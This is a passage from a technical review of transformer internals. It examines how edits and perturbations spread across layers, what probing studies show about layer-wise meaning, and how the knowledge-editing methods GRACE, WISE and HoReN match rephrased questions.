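A change also grows or shrinks as it passes through the layers above. *SIEVE* (2026), a study of how to make vision-language models forget information, gives an upper bound on its final size. If each layer k enlarges a difference in its input by at most a factor K_k, a change made at layer l is at most its original size times K_(l+1) × … × K_L at the output of the last layer, L. With five layers above and a factor of 1.1 at each, the limit is 1.61 times the original size. With a factor of 0.9, it is 0.59 times. The bound can allow growth but doesn't guarantee it, so the actual size has to be measured.

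Jaca, Török and Benedek (2026), in *Chaos in reason*, slightly changed the starting vector of a single token in a 1.5-billion-parameter model. The change grew rapidly in the first few layers, stayed about the same size through the middle layers and shrank in the last layers. In the middle layers, its size was almost exactly proportional to the size of the original change. The same pattern appeared in a 3.8-billion-parameter model from a different family.

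Separate measurements of each part of a layer show that attention and the feed-forward part can both enlarge a change. On average, the feed-forward part does so in all but the first few layers. Normalisation, which rescales a hidden state before each of these parts processes it, works against this growth. The residual stream preserves the change by carrying it past both parts.

The size of a change also affects whether it grows or shrinks in later layers. Jing, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Layer Importance in Layer-wise Sparsity*, added random noise to the output of one layer in the 32-layer LLaMA-2-7B and tracked the resulting difference relative to the size of the hidden states. Noise of 1% grew when they added it in an early layer, but when they added it in most middle or late layers, the layers after it absorbed the noise and turned the hidden states back towards their original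 direction. Noise of 0.01% grew from all three layers they report (1, 12 and 24). They attribute the difference to normalisation, attention and activation functions, which respond almost proportionally to tiny changes but correct larger ones.

Jaca and colleagues saw tiny changes near the output shrink, while Jing and colleagues saw them keep growing. The experiments used different models and measures. Jaca and colleagues also started the change at one token, while Jing and colleagues added noise across the whole sequence. The noise experiment therefore shows how a change persists from layer to layer, but not how it moves between tokens.

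The evidence consistently indicates that changes of an ordinary size are harder to undo when made in early layers. In *Transformer Dynamics* (2025), hidden states displaced at layers 7, 15 and 23 returned towards their usual path more reliably than states displaced at layer 0.

How long a change persists through the layers depends on its direction. *Relevant and Irrelevant* (2026) compares changes along different directions in a trained transformer. One kind persisted for 6.84 layers and another faded within 1.27. Training an edit selects a direction that affects the answer, so an edit may well outlast random noise of the same size.

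Measurements of real edits are rarer. *Revisiting Parameter-Based Knowledge Editing in Large Language Models* (2026) measures how much single edits by five methods, including ROME and MEND, change hidden states over 100,000 inputs. In decoder-only models such as Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, the changes were generally small in most of the edited layers. The change may still be large on the edited prompt itself, which would barely affect an average over so many inputs, but the result suggests that editing a layer need not disturb every token that passes through it.

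### Whether spreading makes an edit hard to train

Changes to lower layers do spread further, at least in decoders. Despite this, several methods can train them. To find the new output vector for ROME, Meng and colleagues replace the feed-forward output at one token, run the rest of the model, and adjust the vector until the intended answer becomes probable. In GPT-J, the vector's effect has to pass through 22 more layers. Fine-tuning a single layer also succeeds at nearly every depth.

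Steering is a harder test because the vector changes every token. *Small Vectors, Big Effects* (Sinii, Balagansky and colleagues, 2025) trained one steering vector at a time, each in a different layer, to improve mathematical reasoning in the 28-layer Qwen2.5-Math-7B and the 32-layer Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. Vectors in most layers raised accuracy, including many in the lower half, which suggests that disturbing every token is not enough to prevent training.

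They also tracked each vector's effect through Qwen's higher layers. One layer later, the hidden states shifted in a similar direction at every token, with a cosine similarity of at least 0.8 to the average shift (1 means the same direction and 0 means unrelated). The similarity then fell but stayed above 0.3, and it rose again near the output, so the higher layers changed the shift but preserved some of its common direction.

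These vectors started at zero, however, so training could increase the disturbance gradually. A patch's value vector starts as random numbers between 0 and 5. In BART-base, where each hidden state has 768 numbers, this vector has a length of about 40 after normalisation removes its average, compared with about 28 for a hidden state whose entries have a variance of 1. The patch's first effect is therefore larger than the state it modifies, and we can infer little about it from the noise experiments, which made changes of 1% or less. Even if edits to low layers are trainable in general, this large starting value could have caused enough spreading to make training difficult in the BART sweep.

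### Spreading as part of how an edit works

Many edits depend on spreading to other tokens, although this is described as a side effect in the argument. If an edit changes the hidden state at a subject's name earlier in the prompt, attention has to carry the change to the final token before it can affect the answer.

An edit made only at the subject's name can come too late in the model to change the answer. Ben-Artzy and Schwartz show this with the question "What is the capital of Italy?". They replaced the hidden state of "Italy" with that of "France" from another prompt. In the lower two thirds of the model, the replacement changed the answer to "Paris". In the top third, the model still answered "Rome", because the final token's hidden state already contained the information needed to answer.

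Studies of edited models also find that edits act through attention in later layers. *The Anatomy of an Edit* (2026) compares models before and after successful edits, including edits made by fine-tuning and ROME, and finds that attention in the middle and later layers contributes most of the shift towards the new answer. In *One Mask to Rule Them All*, Holmov, Youssef and colleagues (2026) studied ROME and MEMIT, a related method that edits several layers. They conclude that both methods write an unusually strong signal into the residual stream, which attracts excessive attention in later layers. In GPT-2 XL, removing the same 10% of the edited layer's weights reversed 82% of ROME edits that weren't used to choose those weights. Blocking those weights during editing cut the success rate from 98% to 38%.

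Attention to the edited signal is therefore necessary for most of these edits. However, Holmov and colleagues argue that the signal suppresses the old fact without erasing it, and that this is why such edits often fail to carry over to related facts.

Spreading can also help with two-hop questions, where later layers have to use the edited fact to find another one. *Addressing the Reasoning Gap* (2026) edits parts of the model that work together across several layers and tracks the entity that links the two facts. The edit changed hidden states most in the middle and later layers, and the linking entity's median rank among possible next tokens at the final layer improved from 1,072 to 34.

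### Effects of a last-layer edit on later text

In a single pass through the model, a last-layer patch affects only the mistaken tokens. During generation, however, the model feeds each new token back in as input. If the patch changes a token, it can therefore alter that token's hidden state in every layer and, through attention, the hidden states of all later tokens.

Sinii and colleagues found that a vector in the last of Qwen's 28 layers achieved more than half of the improvement from training the full model. Its main effect was to make "To" more probable as the first word of the answer. When they instead added "To" to the end of each prompt and ran the model without the vector, accuracy rose by 10 to 11 points, about 75% of the vector's gain. Most of the benefit therefore came from one changed token and the text that the unedited layers produced after it.

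Jaca and colleagues found a similar pattern after very small changes. At first, the original and altered models usually generated the same tokens and differed only in their hidden states. Once the models generated different tokens, the two texts quickly diverged.

Teacher forcing hides this effect, because a patch that changes one prediction cannot then change the input to the next.

### Another explanation for the failure at layers 0 and 1

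Another possible explanation for the failure of the lowest patches is that the hidden states in layers 0 and 1 do not yet distinguish the mistaken input from other inputs. This is an inference from how BART works, and Huang and colleagues did not test it.

When BART predicts the first token of an answer, the decoder's only input token is a start marker, which is the same for every question. The vector entering the feed-forward part of layer 0 differs between questions only because of what the decoder has just collected from the encoder. By layer 5, the decoder has collected from the encoder six times.

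If the vectors are still very similar, the activation loss and the memory loss conflict. Suppose the sum q·k_p + b_p should be 3 for the mistake's vector q_e and −3 for a stored vector q_i. The key then needs a length of at least 6 divided by the distance between q_e and q_i, so vectors ten times closer together need a key ten times longer. If training doesn't find such a key, the memory loss, with its weight of 10, may keep the patch inactive, leaving the mistake uncorrected.

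Similar vectors would also make the spreading worse at the start of training, because the patch's key begins as a rescaled copy of q_e. A token whose vector has the same length as q_e and a cosine similarity of 0.8 to it would activate the new patch about 75% as strongly as the mistake does. The low patch would then act on many tokens, as Huang and colleagues suggest, but the reason would be that its key could not yet separate them.

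This account fits the methods that succeed in low layers. Steering doesn't have to distinguish between inputs, ordinary fine-tuning has no memory loss to satisfy, and ROME uses the subject's name, which is already in the prompt.

To separate the two explanations, researchers could put a patch in layer 0, switch it on by hand at the mistaken token and off everywhere else, and train only its value. If the edit then succeeded, the key would have been the problem. If it still failed, the cause would lie in how the layers above process the change. Repeating the test with a smaller starting value would then show whether the initial disturbance caused the failure.

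## Whether upper layers hold more of a sentence's meaning

Huang and colleagues also suggest that patches in the upper layers of BART's decoder generalised better because upper layers hold more of a sentence's meaning.

This explanation works only if upper layers hold more of a question's meaning than lower ones, a question and its rephrasing produce more similar vectors in the upper layers, and the patch's key responds to what those vectors have in common. The study that Huang and colleagues cite addresses only the first condition, using probing classifiers.

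### How a probing classifier works

A probing classifier, or probe, is a small model that researchers train to predict some property of a text from a language model's hidden states. The language model's weights do not change during this training. To find out whether layer 4 of 12 holds a sentence's tense, researchers run many sentences through the model, record a hidden state after layer 4 for each, and train the probe on these hidden states with the labels "past" and "present". The probe's accuracy on new sentences indicates how much information about tense it could extract from that layer. Training a separate probe on each layer shows where the information is easiest to extract.

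The simplest probe computes w·h + b from a hidden state h and predicts "past" if the result is positive. A patch works in nearly the same way, activating when q·k_p + b_p is positive. But a patch is trained on one mistake and other examples on which it should stay inactive, rather than on many labelled sentences.

### Ten tasks on the 12 layers of BERT

In *What does BERT learn about the structure of language?*, Jawahar, Sagot and Seddah (2019) probed layers 1 to 12 of BERT-base. They used the hidden state of the marker at the start of the input, which collects information from the other tokens through attention. Their ten tasks came from an existing collection that classes them as surface, syntactic or semantic. The table gives accuracy in per cent.

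| Group | What the probe predicts | Layer 1 | Best layer | Layer 12 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Surface | Sentence length | 93.9 | 96.2 (layer 3) | 69.5 |
| Surface | Which word the sentence contains | 24.9 | 69.8 (layer 4) | 49.1 |
| Syntactic | Depth of the syntax tree | 35.9 | 41.3 (layer 6) | 34.7 |
| Syntactic | Sequence of top-level phrases | 63.6 | 84.1 (layer 7) | 76.5 |
| Syntactic | Whether the word order is normal | 50.3 | 87.0 (layer 9) | 86.4 |
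| Semantic | Tense | 82.2 | 90.0 (layer 9) | 89.5 |
| Semantic | Whether the subject is plural | 77.6 | 88.1 (layer 6) | 84.0 |
| Semantic | Whether the object is plural | 76.7 | 82.2 (layer 7) | 78.7 |
| Semantic | Whether a random noun or verb has replaced the original | 49.9 | 65.2 (layer 12) | 65.2 |
| Semantic | Whether two joined clauses have swapped places | 53.9 | 78.7 (layer 9) | 74.9 |

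Jawahar and colleagues conclude that BERT holds surface information at the bottom, syntactic information in the middle and semantic information at the top. Their results fit the claim about surface information well. Accuracy on both surface tasks peaks by layer 4, and accuracy on sentence length then drops by 27 points. Training causes much of that drop. In a copy of BERT with random weights, a probe on layer 12 still predicted sentence length with about 91% accuracy.

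The last part fits the results less well. *A Primer in BERTology* (2020), a survey of research on BERT, calls the conclusion surprising because only one semantic task did best at the last layer, while three others peaked around the middle and then declined considerably. Averaged over the five semantic tasks, accuracy is 68.1% at layer 1, 80.3% at layer 9 and 78.5% at layer 12, about the same as at layer 6. The average for the three syntactic tasks also peaks at layer 9, although it barely changes between layers 6 and 9. These results support preferring the upper half of BERT to its lowest layers, but they give no reason to prefer layer 12 to layer 9.

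Another test in the same study suggested a similar depth. The probe had to predict whether a hidden verb was singular or plural when other nouns stood between it and its subject, as in "The keys to the cabinet are on the table". Harder sentences needed more layers, but not all of them. With four misleading nouns in between, accuracy rose from 20% at layer 1 to 49% at layer 9, then fell to 46% at layer 12.

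The semantic tasks also have little to do with recognising a rephrased question. The ending of a verb or noun often shows its tense or number. To recognise a rephrasing of the zsRE question about when Panzer 58 entered service, an edited model has to identify the subject and the property being asked about. Thousands of unrelated questions have the same tense and a singular subject. None of the ten tasks tests whether two sentences mean the same thing.

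### How many layers a task needs

Tenney, Das and Pavlick (2019), in *BERT Rediscovers the Classical NLP Pipeline*, probed the 24-layer BERT-large with eight tasks about words and phrases within a sentence. Their probe could draw on several layers at once, using a weighted sum of a token's hidden states:

h = γ(s_0 h_0 + s_1 h_1 + … + s_24 h_24)

Here h_0 is the token's vector before the first layer, γ is a scaling factor, and the weights s_l are positive and add up to 1. The probe learns the weights during training, so a large s_l suggests that layer l is useful for the task. The average layer number, weighted by s_l, summarises the result.

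Tenney and colleagues also trained a series of probes, each with access to one more layer than the last, and recorded how much each added layer improved the score. Suppose a probe scores 60 with h_0 alone, 75 after adding layer 1, 80 after adding layer 2 and 82 after adding layer 3. The improvements are 15, 5 and 2, so the average layer at which the probe resolves an example is (1×15 + 2×5 + 3×2) / 22, or about 1.4.

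Both measures put the tasks in roughly the order in which a traditional language-processing system performs them. Parts of speech came first, followed by phrases, grammatical dependencies, semantic roles (who did what to whom) and coreference (which expressions refer to the same thing). Tenney and colleagues found the same general order in the 12-layer BERT-base.

However, this order compares averages, and semantic information was much less concentrated than syntactic information. For two of the semantic tasks, the weights were close to uniform over all the layers. Uniform weights on layers 0 to 24 give an average of 12, so an average near the middle can mean that the information is spread across all the layers. Most examples in many tasks needed only layers 1 to 7 of 24, which Tenney and colleagues attribute to shortcuts based on shallow statistics. The learned weights were concentrated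 in layers 9 to 20, and adding the last one or two layers sometimes lowered the score.

The order can also reverse within a sentence. In "he smoked toronto in the playoffs", the probes first labelled Toronto as a place. In later layers they identified it as the thing "he" had beaten, and only then relabelled it as an organisation, the sports team. The type assigned to a name can therefore depend on a more complex decision about the sentence.

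### The text patterns that activate feed-forward neurons

Geva and colleagues' work is closer to the patching experiment because it studies the keys of feed-forward neurons, the same kind of component as a patch, and because their 16-layer model generates text from left to right. The graduate students who looked for patterns in each key's top 25 passages also labelled each pattern as shallow (such as a recurring sequence of words) or semantic (a recurring topic).

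Shallow patterns dominated layers 1 to 9 of 16, and semantic patterns were more common in layers 10 to 16. A key in layer 1 responded to passages ending in "substitutes". A key in layer 6 combined both kinds, responding to military passages that ended in "base" or "bases". A key in layer 16 responded to passages about television shows that shared no obvious wording.

Only one student labelled each key, but a second test did not depend on human judgement. For each of 1,600 keys, Geva and colleagues removed one token from each of the 50 passages that activated the key most, and measured how the activation changed. Removing the last token generally had a larger effect than removing the first, but it had less effect in the upper layers than in the lower ones. The upper keys therefore depended less on the exact last word of the passage.

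This is the best older evidence for Huang and colleagues' explanation. If existing neurons in upper layers can respond to a topic regardless of its wording, the vectors entering those layers must contain information that a new neuron could use in the same way. But sentences on the same topic often differ in meaning. A patch that recognised only the topic of television would activate equally on rephrasings of a question about one show and on questions about every other show.

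### What the probing results leave open

Tenney and colleagues caution that finding a linguistic pattern with a probe does not show how the model uses it. *Computation Over Geometry* (2026), for example, tested whether models recognise that two sentences have the same meaning. The internal states of Llama 3 and Mistral distinguished matching from non-matching pairs with a score of 0.90, but the models' own answers scored only 0.61, so the answers mostly failed to express information that was present in the states.

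This objection is weaker for patches because a patch reads the hidden state with its own key, and so can use information that the rest of the model does not use. But a patch is trained on a single mistake, so the information has to stand out for the patch to pick it up. A probe trained on many labelled sentences can find a weak signal that a patch would miss.

*Integrating Linguistic Theory and Neural Language Models* (2022) notes in its review of probing that a powerful probe may also score well by learning the task itself, instead of revealing what the hidden states already contain. The comparison with an untrained BERT partly controls for this, and it changes some of the results. In predicting whether the object is plural, the trained model was more accurate at layer 12 than at layer 1, but its advantage over the untrained model was smaller, at 18.4 points compared with 26.3.

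The distinction between syntax and semantics is uncertain in this research. *Do Syntactic Probes Probe Syntax?* (2021) argues that research on syntactic probing has confused the two, which makes it risky to assign syntax to the middle layers and semantics to the top. *How is BERT surprised?* (2021) reports wide agreement that BERT's middle layers hold the most syntactic information, but adds that probing results depend somewhat on which linguistic theory researchers used to label the data.

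The BERT results are also hard to apply to BART's decoder. BERT's layer 1 receives raw token vectors, but eight layers, six of them in the encoder, have already run before a patch in BART's decoder layer 2 acts. If BART followed BERT's ordering, its superficial layers would be at the bottom of the encoder, where Huang and colleagues placed no patches.

Depth could still matter within the decoder. A patch in layer 5 receives a vector that has collected information from the encoder more times than the vector reaching a patch in layer 2, so it may contain more about the question. Patches in higher layers could then generalise better, even if all of that information was already semantic when it left the encoder.

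### Middle layers in decoder models

Research on larger decoders has since moved attention from the top layers to the middle ones. In *Layer by Layer*, Skean, Arefin and colleagues (2025) used the output of every layer as an embedding, a vector that represents a whole text, and tested these embeddings on 32 tasks that involved classifying texts, grouping similar ones and ranking them by relevance. The models included BERT, the decoders Pythia and Llama 3, and Mamba, which is not a transformer.

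In nearly every task, some intermediate layer beat the last one. The average improvement ranged from 2% to 16%, and the best layer was often around the middle. Picking the best of many intermediate layers after seeing the scores favours them over the last layer, but chance alone is unlikely to produce gains this large at a similar depth in different kinds of model.

To investigate the cause, Skean and colleagues measured how varied the hidden states within a text are at each layer. If Z is the matrix of those hidden states, one row per token, and p_i is each eigenvalue of ZZᵀ divided by the sum of all its eigenvalues, the measure is

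S = −(p_1 log p_1 + p_2 log p_2 + …)

If four tokens have hidden states of equal length at right angles to one another, every p_i is 1/4 and S is log 4, or about 1.39. If all four hidden states point in the same direction, one p_i is 1, the others are 0, and S is 0. A low S therefore means the layer represents the tokens in a compressed form.

In Pythia, this value fell sharply in the middle layers, and more so in larger models. In BERT, it stayed fairly high throughout. Skean and colleagues suggest that a decoder's middle layers discard low-level detail while keeping the information that the tasks need. The middle layers also changed the most during training, while the earliest layers soon settled.

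They attribute the dip to training a model to predict what comes next. In four image models that do not predict an image piece by piece, accuracy at recognising objects rose until the last layers. A fifth, AIM, predicts the next patch of an image much as a language model predicts the next token, and its accuracy peaked in the middle layers. If this explanation is right, the training objective, as well as the architecture, affects which layers best represent the input. BART's decoder learned to predict the next token, so in this respect it resembles Pythia more than BERT.

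Two other studies directly compare sentences with the same meaning. *Differential syntactic and semantic encoding in LLMs* (2026) finds that the similarity between paraphrases' hidden states is low in early layers and high in central ones, while randomly paired sentences have a similarity of 0 at every layer. The paper suggests that early layers still reflect the different words and sentence structures, which later layers combine into a common meaning.

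*The Transfer Neurons Hypothesis* (2025) makes a similar comparison between languages. It measures the average cosine similarity between sentences and their translations, minus the average for sentences that are not translations of each other. Across several language pairs and models, translations had relatively similar hidden states in the middle layers. Because translations often share few words, this is stronger evidence of a common representation of meaning than similarity between two English sentences that share most of their wording.

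### The last layers and the next token

The last layers of a decoder increasingly prepare the hidden state for predicting the next token. Lombardo, Trimigno and Cagnoni (2026), in *A Geometric Perspective on Next-Token Prediction in Large Language Models*, studied this in eight Qwen2.5 and OLMo2 models with 1 to 32 billion parameters.

They compared two ways of reading a prediction from an intermediate layer. The logit lens applies the model's final output matrix directly to the hidden state. Their alternative first applies a learned correction,

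h̃_l = (I + A_l)h_l + b_l

where the matrix A_l and the vector b_l translate the hidden state of layer l into the form that the output matrix expects. If the corrected version finds the right token and the logit lens does not, the layer already contains the prediction but stores it in a different form.

In roughly the first fifth of the layers, the corrected reading already matched the model's final choice at 20% to 35% of positions, while the logit lens matched it at about 1%. Over the next three fifths, the match rate rose to about 56% for the corrected reading but only 3% to 10% for the logit lens. In the last fifth, the logit lens's rate rose to between 30% and 50%.

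The layers' changes to the hidden state also became up to ten times larger in this last phase and, in most models, were concentrated in fewer directions. The feed-forward part contributed more than attention in every model. Deeper models had more layers in the middle phase but almost the same number in the last one, so "the last fifth" is an average rather than a fixed proportion. The evidence is correlational, because Lombardo and colleagues did not alter the layers to test what each phase does.

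*How Do LLMs Use Their Depth?* (2025) reaches a compatible result. Early layers tend to predict common tokens, and later layers replace about 60% to 80% of these predictions. The exact timing varies between studies. Using the logit lens, *Unraveling Token Prediction Refinement and Identifying Essential Layers in Language Models* (2025) finds that the correct next token emerges around the middle layers and that later layers mainly make it more probable. One of its examples uses GPT-2, so the difference may reflect the models as well as the method.

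Geva and colleagues also tested whether each neuron's value predicts the next token. They used the output matrix to find the token that the value makes most probable, and checked whether it was the next word in the passage that activated the neuron most. The two almost never matched in layers 1 to 10 of 16, but from layer 11 the match rate rose quickly to 3.5%, compared with 0.0004% for a random token. Semantic patterns had become more common among the keys at layer 10, almost the same depth at which the values began to predict the next token.

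This overlap suggests another explanation for the BART result. Suppose the unedited model gives the same wrong answer, "1862", to a question and its rephrasing. The vectors entering the last feed-forward layer may then be similar because the model is about to produce "18" in both cases. A patch trained on one question could therefore activate on the other because of the shared prediction rather than the shared meaning. Huang and colleagues did not test this, but researchers could compare rephrasings that led to the same mistake with rephrasings that led to a different one. If the patch generalised much better to the first group, the shared prediction would explain at least part of the effect.

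The same mechanism would make patches activate on unrelated questions with the same original answer, such as CounterFact's neighbouring prompts. That could have contributed to the very low locality that Yao and colleagues measured for last-layer patches in GPT-J. Locality was much higher in the later test, so the problem is avoidable.

### Containing a meaning and recognising a paraphrase

A layer can contain the meaning of a sentence without giving two paraphrases similar hidden states. Suppose each hidden state has three numbers, the first representing meaning and the other two representing wording:

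- original question: (1, 3, 0)
- rephrasing with the same meaning: (1, 0, 3)
- question with similar wording but a different meaning: (−1, 3, 0)

A probe that uses only the first number of the hidden state identifies the meaning perfectly. But the original's cosine similarity is 0.1 with its rephrasing and 0.8 with the question that has a different meaning. An edit that compares whole hidden states would therefore match the original to the wrong question, so the distance between paraphrases matters for any edit triggered by stored activations.

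Real models show a milder version of this problem. *On the Persistent Effects of Lexicality in Large Language Models* (2026) compares each sentence with a paraphrase and with one that shares many of its words but has a different meaning. The shared words made the mismatched sentences look too similar, and this persisted throughout the models' depth. Training models specifically to produce embeddings reduced the effect but did not remove it.

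The effect also appears for single words. In nine models with 110 million to 70 billion parameters, *Polysemanticity or Polysemy?* (2026) finds that two uses of the same word with different meanings overlap more than two different words with the same meaning do. By this measure, a "bank" that lends money would resemble the "bank" of a river more than it would resemble a "lender". The pattern held at every layer, but a study of single words cannot show how strongly it affects whole questions.

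These findings are compatible with the high similarity of paraphrases in middle layers. Paraphrases can be much closer to each other than to random sentences and still be further apart than two sentences that differ by one important word. A test against random sentences, like the one Huang and colleagues used for locality, would not detect this.

*Computation Over Geometry* suggests why it is hard to make a patch recognise rephrasings by choosing a better layer. The paper used pairs of sentences with closely matched wording, and only some pairs had the same meaning. Models distinguished the pairs better when they processed both sentences together than a classifier did by comparing hidden states from two separate passes, even after the classifier was trained on 49,000 pairs. The gap appeared in decoders, encoders and encoder-decoder models. A patch always relies on separate passes, because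 training fixes its key before the model processes the rephrasing.

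## Recognising a rephrased input: edits triggered by stored activations

Some editing methods store an activation vector from the edited input and apply the edit only when a new input's vector at the same layer is close enough to the stored one. Such an edit generalises only to rephrasings that pass this test, however well it corrects the original question.

### When a radius can work

Let the key k be the vector that the edited input produced at the chosen layer, and let d(x) be the distance from k to the vector that another input x produces there. An edit with radius r applies whenever d(x) < r. It works perfectly if

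d(rephrasing) < r ≤ d(unrelated input)

for every rephrasing and every unrelated input. Such a radius exists only if the farthest rephrasing is closer to the key than the nearest unrelated input.

The table gives invented distances for one edited question at three layers of a 12-layer model. The radius is 3 at each layer.

| Layer | Distances of two rephrasings | Distances of two unrelated questions | The edit applies to |
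|---|---|---|---|
| 2 of 12 | 1.5 and 2.6 | 2.0 and 2.8 | all four questions |
| 6 of 12 | 1.2 and 2.4 | 5.5 and 8.0 | the two rephrasings |
| 11 of 12 | 12 and 20 | 45 and 60 | none of them |

No radius would work at layer 2, because one unrelated question is closer to the key than one of the rephrasings. At layer 11, all distances are larger, perhaps because the vectors are longer, but a radius of 30 would separate the questions about as well as a radius of 3 does at layer 6. Using the same radius at every layer would wrongly suggest that rephrasings can't be recognised at layer 11.

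### How GRACE stores and matches edits

GRACE stores its keys, values and radii in a list called a codebook, along with the answer each entry should produce. In their T5 experiments, Hartvigsen and colleagues attached the codebook to the second weight matrix of a feed-forward layer. Each key there is a pattern of 1,024 neuron activations, and each value is a vector of 512 numbers that replaces the matrix's output.

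For each new input, GRACE measures the Euclidean distance to the nearest key. If the input falls within that key's radius, the stored value replaces the output only at the last token of the prompt.

When the model makes a mistake, GRACE updates the codebook. Let d be the distance from the mistake's vector to the nearest key, r that key's radius, and r₀ the starting radius of new entries.

- **Add:** if the codebook is empty or d is greater than r + r₀, GRACE creates an entry with the mistake's vector as its key. It then trains the value for up to 100 steps to produce the correct answer.
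- **Expand:** if d is smaller and the nearest entry has the same answer, GRACE increases that entry's radius to r + r₀, which is always enough to cover the new input.
- **Split:** if d is smaller but the answers differ, GRACE creates a new entry and sets both radii to d/2.

Suppose r and r₀ are both 1 and d is 1.6. If the answers match, the existing radius grows to 2. If they differ, both entries get a radius of 0.8, so their regions touch without overlapping.

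Expanding an entry lets GRACE learn from rephrasings that arrive as further mistakes. The main T5 experiment used 200 questions in five wordings each, and GRACE handled all 1,000 edits with 137 keys. One key covered three ways of asking what type of voice Gemma Bosini has. But there were fewer keys than questions, so some keys probably covered different questions with the same answer, which can happen because the rule for expanding an entry compares only the answers.

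### The sweep over T5's encoder

Hartvigsen and colleagues then tested how the choice of layer affects generalisation. They placed the codebook in encoder layers 0, 2, 4 and 6 of a 60-million-parameter T5 model, whose eight encoder layers are numbered 0 to 7. They took 1,000 zsRE questions with ten rephrasings each, split the wordings at random into edits and held-out tests, and made 3,000 edits in a row. They repeated this with different starting radii.

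Layers 2 and 4 generalised well with starting radii of 0.1 and 3.0. They also retained past edits and the model's performance on its original test questions. Layer 6 did not generalise at all at small radii, and it retained past edits poorly. Layer 0 generalised worse than layers 2 and 4. Layers 0 and 6 used more keys than the middle layers but harmed performance on the original test questions less, as expected if few new inputs fell within an existing radius.

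Hartvigsen and colleagues suggest that GRACE works best in layers that place inputs with the same meaning near one another. The key counts fit this explanation, but they are indirect evidence because they also depend on the radius. Layer 6 could have been at a disadvantage simply because its distances were larger, like those at layer 11 in the invented example. But larger radii did not remove the difference. Layers 0 and 6 generalised worse over the full range tested, and layer 6 was unstable at a starting radius of 2.0.

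Late encoder layers may also have trouble correcting the answer even for the original question. In a separate test on up to 1,000 inputs, edits in layer 7 of the encoder often failed to do so. As with any top-layer edit, a value inserted at one token there stays at that token until the decoder runs. This could explain why replacing the output at more tokens seemed to help at layer 7 in the same test, while replacing only the last token's output worked best at layer 2. However, edit success at layer 7 was too low for a firm conclusion.

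At layer 4, edits seem to have been limited mainly by whether held-out questions were recognised. When a question fell within a key's radius, the model usually answered it correctly. But with a starting radius of 0.1, only 60% of held-out questions fell within any key's radius by the end of a 1,000-input run.

The held-out wordings were also an easier test than a rephrasing after a single edit, because the edits could include several wordings of the same question, so GRACE could expand a key before the test.

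### WISE: a copied layer and a trained router

Wang, Li and colleagues (2024), in *WISE*, replace the fixed distance with a test that the editor trains. They copy the second weight matrix W of one feed-forward layer and train only the copy, W′, on the edits. The original matrix is the main memory and the copy is the side memory. A router chooses between them by computing

score = ‖a(W′ − W)‖

where a is the vector of neuron activations that the input produces. The score is the size of the difference between the two matrices' outputs. WISE records the lowest score of any edited input, and a new input uses the copy only if its score is higher than that.

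Training adds a penalty whenever an unrelated input scores above 5, an edited input scores below 20, or the gap between them is less than 10. If the lowest score among the edits is 21, a rephrasing that scores 23 uses the copy and can get the new answer. One that scores 18 uses the original matrix and gets the old answer, even though its score is far above that of a typical unrelated question.

GRACE's distance includes every difference between two vectors, even those that come only from wording. The WISE router can learn to ignore some of these differences, because training changes W′ and therefore which activations score highly. To encourage this, Wang and colleagues also train each edit with ten random token sequences placed before the prompt.

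The layer sweep tested the side memory at different depths in LLaMA-2-7B, whose 32 layers are numbered 0 to 31, using edits to zsRE facts. Layers 0, 1 and 31 did badly, with locality as low as 9.6%, which means the router was sending most unrelated questions to the side memory. Intermediate layers did better than the early ones, and mid-to-late layers did best. Layer 26 reached about 80% on both edit success and generalisation, with 100% locality.

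The 80% is hard to interpret because the description of the sweep does not give the number of edits. In the main experiments at layer 27, edit success was 90% and generalisation 81% after 100 edits, falling to 77% and 72% after 1,000. *LadderEdit* (2026) reports still lower generalisation for WISE after 2,000 edits, at 52% in two separate settings. The sweep's results at layer 26 would be consistent with several hundred edits.

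Wang and colleagues suggest that the early layers fail because they represent basic grammar, and that the last layer fails because it directly controls the choice of the next token. They base the first explanation on the BERT probing studies that Huang and colleagues also used, and the sweep tests neither explanation. The thresholds could also cause these failures. The router's score grows with the size of the activations, which can vary widely between layers, but the paper lists only one set of thresholds. Thresholds that suit layer 26 could be far too low or too high at layers 0 and 31, just as a fixed radius could be.

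### Why the best depth differs

In both sweeps the best layer came before the last one, but it was later in the model for WISE than for GRACE. GRACE generalised best at layers 2 and 4 of T5's eight encoder layers, which are around the middle of the encoder and before the entire decoder. WISE did best at layer 26 of 32 in a decoder-only model, more than four fifths of the way through.

The type of model may explain part of the difference, because attention is bidirectional in T5's encoder but not in a decoder. Hartvigsen and colleagues also chose a late layer for GRACE in GPT-2 XL, layer 35 of 48 (numbered from 0), because edits succeeded less consistently in the layers above it. However, their experiment did not measure generalisation to rephrasings.

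GRACE generalised poorly in LLaMA-2-7B even when it edited a late layer. At layer 27, its generalisation on zsRE was 36% after one edit and 8% after 1,000, compared with 92% and 72% for WISE. The unedited model already scored 36% on the dataset, so a single GRACE edit may not have helped with rephrasings. The score later fell below that level, which suggests that some rephrasings activated the wrong edit. Locality stayed at 100%, but the locality questions came from a different dataset and were less likely to resemble an edited question.

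One of the two reasons Wang and colleagues give for this failure is that repeated splits shrink the radii until rephrasings fall outside them. Starting with a larger radius, even 500, doesn't help, because a split sets both radii to half the distance between the keys. In a crowded codebook, a rephrasing therefore has to be no farther from its own key than half the distance between that key and a nearby one with a different answer. In the T5 experiments, expanding the keys' radii as new wordings arrived could offset this, but the LLaMA experiments edited only one wording of each question.

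The other suggested reason is that, in decoder-only models, the last token of a prompt represents the prompt's meaning poorly. If so, averaging the activations of several tokens should help.

### Better matching at a fixed layer

In *HoReN*, Fang, Xie and Ran (2026) tested this more directly. They placed a GRACE-style codebook at layer 29 of the 32 in LLaMA-3.1-8B and varied only how the codebook compares its keys with new inputs. In every version, they averaged the activations over the last 60% of the prompt's tokens. The table shows the results in per cent after 1,000 zsRE edits.

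| How the codebook compares vectors | Edit success | Generalisation | Locality |
|---|---|---|---|
| Euclidean distance, as in GRACE | 100 | 7 | 100 |
| The same after scaling each vector to length 1 | 100 | 33 | 100 |
| HoReN's full method | 99 | 93 | 99 |

Averaging over tokens left GRACE at 7%, so its reliance on the last token can't be the main reason it generalised badly here. Scaling the vectors to the same length, so that they differ only in direction, helped more. Fang and colleagues argue that a vector's length depends largely on the form of the prompt.

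HoReN then adds one more step. Before testing for a match, it moves the new vector slightly towards the stored keys it most resembles:

q ← normalise(0.9q + 0.1q_new)

Here q is the new input's vector and q_new is a weighted average of the stored keys, scaled to length 1, with most of the weight on the keys closest to q. If q closely resembles just one key, with a cosine similarity of 0.82, the step raises the similarity to about 0.852, just above HoReN's threshold of 0.85 for this model. An unrelated input is about equally distant from many keys, so the step brings it no closer to any one of them in particular.

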